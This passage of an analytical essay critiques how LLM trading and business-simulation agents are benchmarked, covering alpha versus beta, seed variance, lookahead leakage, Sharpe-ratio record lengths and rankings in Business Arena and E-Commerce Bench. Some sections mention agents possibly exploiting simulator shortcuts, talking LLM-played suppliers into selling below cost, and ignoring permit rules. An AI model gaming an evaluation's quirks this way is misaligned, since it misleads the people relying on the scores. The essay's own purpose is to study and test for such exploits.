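where r is the portfolio's return on a given day, m is the market's return, c is the return on cash, and ε is the unexplained remainder. A portfolio with half its money in an index fund and half in cash has a beta of 0.5 and an alpha of zero. In 2022, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost 18.6%. The half-and-half portfolio would have lost about 9%, so its owner would have beaten the market by nine points without picking a single stock.

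*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this kind of split to 91 runs of six models from four vendors. The agents traded 56 large US stocks in replays of a 2026 rally, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and chose its trades after every fifth market close, seeing only headlines published before that close. Its orders went through at the next morning's opening price, with costs deducted. The regression also accounted for investing in small companies, growth stocks and recent winners.

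Much of the agents' performance relative to the market came from how much cash they held. In 2022, with 44% of their money in stocks on average, all six models lost less than the index fund. In 2026, with 57% in stocks, all six trailed it. No run had a statistically significant alpha, but this is weak evidence against a positive alpha. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so it would have to be about 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a large positive alpha unlikely for agents of this kind.

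An agent chooses how much of its money to put in stocks, so holding cash can be a good decision. But being right about the market's direction once is little evidence of skill, and the agents got it wrong in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak, 14% at the March low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Wang also reports that a simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. The rule was the most profitable of five in both periods, so this comparison makes it look better than it is. In 2022, the rule lost more than five of the six models did.

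### Models that ran once

Two runs of the same model that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Wang concludes that a single run can't rank most of these models. The evidence for the ranking may be weaker still. If returns are normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for one run. The 2026 averages come from six runs of one model, four of another, three of a third, and one run of each of the other three, including the top model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If all six models were equally good, the highest and lowest of these averages would still be about 9 points apart on average.

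This calculation assumes that runs vary equally in every period. The 5.2-point figure appears to pool all three periods, so the variation in 2026 alone may have been smaller. Even when Wang repeated runs with the same model, period and seed, the returns differed by 5.4 points on average, although small changes to the code may explain part of this.

### Testing 9,101 trades

A year's return is a single outcome, but the 91 runs contain 9,101 purchases and sales. For each one, Wang compared the stock's return over the next five trading days with the index fund's. A purchase counted as good if the stock beat the fund, and a sale counted as good if the stock did worse. The decisions averaged −0.10% by this measure, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%, and half were good. The stocks the agents sold went on to beat the fund by 0.32%.

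Wang then replaced the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. The agents' runs ranked on average at the 54th percentile of their random versions, compared with the 50th expected if the agents had no ability to choose between stocks in a sector. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while four or five would be expected at each end by chance.

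Because the random versions trade on the same days, in the same sectors and in the same direction, the test measures only the choice of stock. It can't show whether buying anything that day was a good idea. The number of decisions also overstates the evidence, since many fell on the same days and depended on the same news.

Wang also tested two of the models without any headlines. Returns changed by only −0.3 points on average, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. These results come from general-purpose models that made one call per decision, without tools or long memory, and traded some of the most closely watched stocks in the world. An agent with its own data or a faster news feed might do better.

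### How long a trading record has to be

The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average yearly return above cash, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If the average is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the average over Y independent years has a standard error of σ/√Y. Dividing μ by this standard error gives the t-statistic:

t = μ / (σ/√Y) = S × √Y

where S is the Sharpe ratio. A t-statistic of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance, and reaching it takes (2/S)² years:

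| True Sharpe ratio | Time until t is 2 on average |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 9.3 | 17 days |

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) gives the figure of eleven years. That figure is optimistic, because a strategy with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold by then. For an 80% chance, it needs about 22 years. Trading more often shortens the wait only if the additional trades raise the yearly ratio. In a 17-day contest, an agent would need a ratio of about 9 to reach the threshold.

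These times also assume that someone picked the strategy in advance. Gencay had an agent based on GPT-4.1 propose 100 strategies, and recorded every test it ran. On the data used for the search, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks. With that many attempts, luck alone could be expected to produce a best ratio of about 1.21. Over the next four years, the strategy's ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7%, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

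No correction for luck can detect that an agent had access to future data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, and it passed the correction for repeated searching with the highest possible score. Real leaks are harder to notice. Wang tested a rule that trades on company news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which paired evening headlines with that afternoon's closing price. When the rule traded at the next opening after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade. A language model's training data may also include information about the test period. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how individual stocks moved in 2022, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training, the correlation was 0.25.

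### An audit of 91 papers

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined how often research on language-model trading deals with these problems. Zhang fixed the list of 91 papers, the questions and five predictions before starting. Of the 75 papers that contained a trading test, 51% deducted no trading costs, and the median test covered 12 months. In 51 papers, the test period was not known to fall after the model's training data ended, and only one of those papers controlled for what the model might remember. Only five papers deducted costs, controlled for leaks and reported how many trials they had run.

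Thirteen papers reported a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. By the formula above, a ratio of 2.0 over the median test length of 12 months gives a t-statistic of 2. That is about the usual threshold for significance, so it leaves no margin to account for strategies that the researchers tried and dropped. The t-statistic is only a rough estimate because the two medians come from different groups of papers.

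Zhang's predictions about short tests and missing controls for leaks held up, but the other three failed. More papers than expected reported a number of trials, although 13 of the 23 numbers were counts of repeated runs of one strategy, not of the strategies searched. There were too few Sharpe ratios to show whether they were lower in longer tests or in tests with costs. The papers came from one curated collection, language models did most of the coding, and Zhang sells research tools in this field. However, others can check the counts against the released quotations.

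Leaving out costs can change how agents rank, because Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, found that costs don't lower every agent's return equally. Five language-model policies and seven standard trading rules traded the same simulated price paths, while Xue changed only how their orders went through. In volatile markets, the agreement between Sharpe-ratio rankings with immediate trades and those with delays and partial trades was only 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In calm markets it was 0.82. Each run had only 12 decisions, and both estimates are very uncertain, with overlapping intervals of 0 to 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.94. Rankings by total return were more stable, with an agreement of 0.70 in volatile markets.

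### Running a simulated shop

Researchers can run the same month of a simulated business as often as they like, which they can't do in a live market. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian et al., 2026), an agent has $80,000 and 30 days to run an export shop. It buys stock from suppliers, sets prices, answers buyers, pays tariffs and applies for permits. The supplier offers come from real listings on Alibaba.com. Fifteen models each ran the shop ten times, and their average final net worth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent lost money in 51% of the runs.

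A shop costs $200 a day to keep open, so an agent that bought and sold nothing should finish with about $74,000. An expert-designed strategy that used only information available to the agents finished with a net worth of $436,195. The best model gained less than a third as much. Better decisions may not explain the whole difference, since the people who wrote the strategy also designed the market and probably had a good idea of what was worth estimating. The strategy was also the best of several in that world, so its result may include some luck.

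Final net worth also depends on the simulator's rules. The k-th sale without the required permit costs the agent

max($500, 15% of the order) × min(k, 5)

so every violation from the fifth onwards costs at least $2,500. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. Adding the fines back to its net worth gives $72,606, close to the result of doing nothing. If every violation had cost a flat $500 and the agent had behaved the same way, it would have finished with about $61,000, and the ninefold gap between the best and worst models would have shrunk to about threefold. Trading without permits is still a flaw, because the agent could look up the rules. But the size of the fine determines how much this flaw counts compared with bad pricing.

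### How far a reliability of 0.944 reaches

Pan and colleagues report a reliability of 0.944 for the ten-run averages and a correlation of 0.898 between rankings from separate sets of five runs. All the runs used the same world condition, so both figures measure how well the results would repeat in that world.

Let V be the variance of the models' true average scores in this world, and S the variance of a single run around its model's average. The reliability of ten-run averages is then

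V / (V + S/10) = 0.944

which makes S about 0.59V. A ranking based on one run per model would have a reliability of only 0.63, so running each model ten times clearly helped.

For other worlds, we have to split V into two parts. Let M be the variance of the models' average scores across all the worlds the simulator could produce, and W the variance that arises because some models suit this particular world better than others. The expected correlation between the models' scores here and their scores in a new world is

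M / (M + W + S/10) = 0.944 × M/V

if the variances are similar in both worlds. If half of V comes from how well the models suit this world, the correlation is 0.47. If all of V does, it is zero. Runs in a single world can't separate M from W, so 0.944 is only an upper limit. With 1,000 runs per model, the reliability would rise above 0.999, but M/V would be just as unknown.

Business simulations also differ in whether they fix an agent's rivals. In Business Arena, each agent competes alone against 60 scripted sellers, so the tested models can't interfere with each other. CoffeeBench also fixes the rivals. CEO Arena varies both the rivals and the seeds, which adds variation between runs but can show whether an agent's lead depends on whom it faces.

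### Tracing profits to actions

Pan and colleagues also trace each gain or loss back to the actions that led to it. In one example, two agents face the same new tariff. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks up the new rate, adjusts its prices, and earns $2,136.48 on the resulting order. MiniMax M2.5 leaves tariffs and shipping out of its minimum price and loses $34.15 on its order. The orders came from two different shops, so the difference between these amounts doesn't measure the value of the better response. Tracing shows what followed an action, but not what the agent would have earned with a different one. Rewarding agents for these traced profits could therefore reinforce some lucky choices.

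Some mistakes are visible before the result is known. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 charged the same price in every country, although it had recognized that delivery costs differed. As a result, it sold 98 of 142 orders for less than they cost to supply. Bad luck is not a good explanation, because the agent had the information to avoid these losses.

To estimate the value of an alternative action, the judge can return to a saved point in a run, change the action and let the run continue. Business Arena's software allows this by restoring the model's context, its files and the exact state of the market. Each action needs several continuations, because a language model may behave differently every time. If the same model continues the run, the judge learns how good the action was given that model's habits. If the expert strategy continues it instead, the result is closer to the value lost in the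 three-part split of mistakes and luck.

### Shortcuts in the simulator

High scores would mean little if an agent could get them by exploiting quirks of the simulator. Pan and colleagues tested this with scripted shops that differed in how they handled one part of the business. In each test, one shop used the part as intended, another neglected it and a third tried a shortcut. The table shows how much each shop earned compared with the better of the two bad approaches:

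| Part of the business | As intended | Neglect | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing products | +$63,600 | −$14,600 (buying blindly in bulk) | $0 (only the cheapest products) |
| Pricing | +$50,300 | −$58,100 (prices near cost) | $0 (extreme markups) |
| Tariffs | +$25,900 | $0 (no choice of route) | −$3,700 (US sales regardless of tariffs) |
| Market events | +$6,600 | −$17,300 (ignoring events) | $0 (following every rumour) |
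| Customer service | +$5,600 | −$100 (ignoring inquiries) | $0 (generic replies) |

The intended approach won every time, which is good evidence against these shortcuts. But the designers could test only shortcuts they had thought of, and a capable agent might find a different one. Pan and colleagues used ten seeds for most of these tests, so testing the models themselves in several worlds seems feasible, although it would cost more.

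### Does a deterministic world remove luck?

In Vending-Bench, an older simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, language models play the suppliers. Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) object in *E-Commerce Bench* that this makes prices vary from run to run and lets a persuasive agent talk a supplier into selling below cost. In their own simulation, an agent runs up to four online stores for a year. Fixed rules determine what customers buy and which prices suppliers accept, and a language model only puts the suppliers' decisions into words. Fan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome are due entirely to the agents, not to chance.

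The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the world is deterministic. Suppose someone draws a winning lottery number, seals it in an envelope and then lets people choose theirs. Each person's winnings depend only on their choice, and anyone who picks the same number again will win the same amount. Winning is still luck, because nobody could know what was in the envelope. In E-Commerce Bench, an agent that stocks up on food just before an unannounced storm raises demand for it is lucky in the same way.

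The agents also add randomness. Qwen3.7-Max played the same year five times and finished with between ¥6,290 and ¥358,790. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the suppliers' messages and the advertised delivery times can also vary between runs. A deterministic world still removes one source of variation and lets others check results exactly. To find out how much of an agent's profit depends on the fixed events, the researchers would have to rerun the models with a different calendar and seed.

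### Reading one ranking

E-Commerce Bench's ranking is a good one to check because Fan and colleagues report each model's standard deviation. They ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with average final assets of ¥1,431,000, followed by Fable 5 with ¥805,000 and GPT-5.5 with ¥702,000.

Every agent started with ¥100,000. Daily charges come from open stores and stored goods, so an agent that never opened a store should have kept its money. Three of the models averaged less than the starting amount. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with 1,264 times as much as the last model, Qwen3.5-Plus. The ratio is this large mainly because Qwen3.5-Plus ended with only about ¥1,100 on average. If it had ended with another ¥1,100, the ratio would have halved. The ranking doesn't include an expert strategy for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5.6 Sol came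 close to the highest possible profit or missed most of it.

To check whether chance could explain the gap between two models' mean profits, we can divide the gap by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/5), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of each model's profits across its runs. With five runs per model, the gap is significant at the 5% level if this ratio is above roughly 2.4.

| Models compared | Gap | Standard error | Ratio |
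|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | ¥626,000 | ¥164,000 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | ¥729,000 | ¥339,000 | 2.2 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | ¥103,000 | ¥319,000 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and GLM 5.2 (high) | ¥115,000 | ¥74,000 | 1.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Fable 5 is hard to explain by chance. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is larger but less certain, because GPT-5.5's results varied so much. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could almost as easily have finished in the opposite order, and reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 380 runs of each. Fan and colleagues, who belong to the team that makes Qwen, also highlight Qwen3.8-Max-Preview as the best open-weight model, 38% ahead of GLM 5.2. That lead could easily be due to chance, and testing it would take about 17 runs of each model.

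GPT-5.5's average also combines very different outcomes, since two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17. If those two ended with almost nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.2 million. Someone who wants the highest expected wealth might still choose GPT-5.5 over Fable 5 after more testing, but Fable 5 never went bankrupt, so anyone who mainly needs the business to survive should prefer it.

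All the models faced the same world, so differences in circumstance can't explain the gaps between their results. As in Business Arena, however, we don't know whether the order would hold in another world. Settings matter too. GLM 5.2 averaged ¥301,000 with its reasoning effort set to high and ¥115,000 with it set to max, although this is only one of many gaps a reader could pick out. Such a ranking therefore compares models with particular settings and tools, and the same model could rank differently with others.

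The suppliers respond to how the agent bargains, and make smaller concessions to an agent that concedes quickly. External regret would be misleading here, because a tougher agent would have received different offers. But nobody in the simulation predicts the agent's policy in advance, so the dispute about Newcomb's problem doesn't arise.

More detailed records show some mistakes directly. An agent goes bankrupt after ten consecutive mornings with a negative bank balance. The agents started 177 days in total with a negative balance. On 66 of those days, they already had enough money in their sales account to cover the shortfall and only had to withdraw it. They had enough information to do so, so leaving the money there was a mistake regardless of what happened next.

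Even the richest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, made costly choices. It spent 18.5% of its order budget on fraudulent suppliers, and only two other models spent a larger share. Part of that may be bad luck, because some frauds looked like ordinary suppliers until the goods arrived, and for most models the share varied widely between runs. But Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 0.1% on such suppliers in the same world, and it finished with less than a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol's assets.
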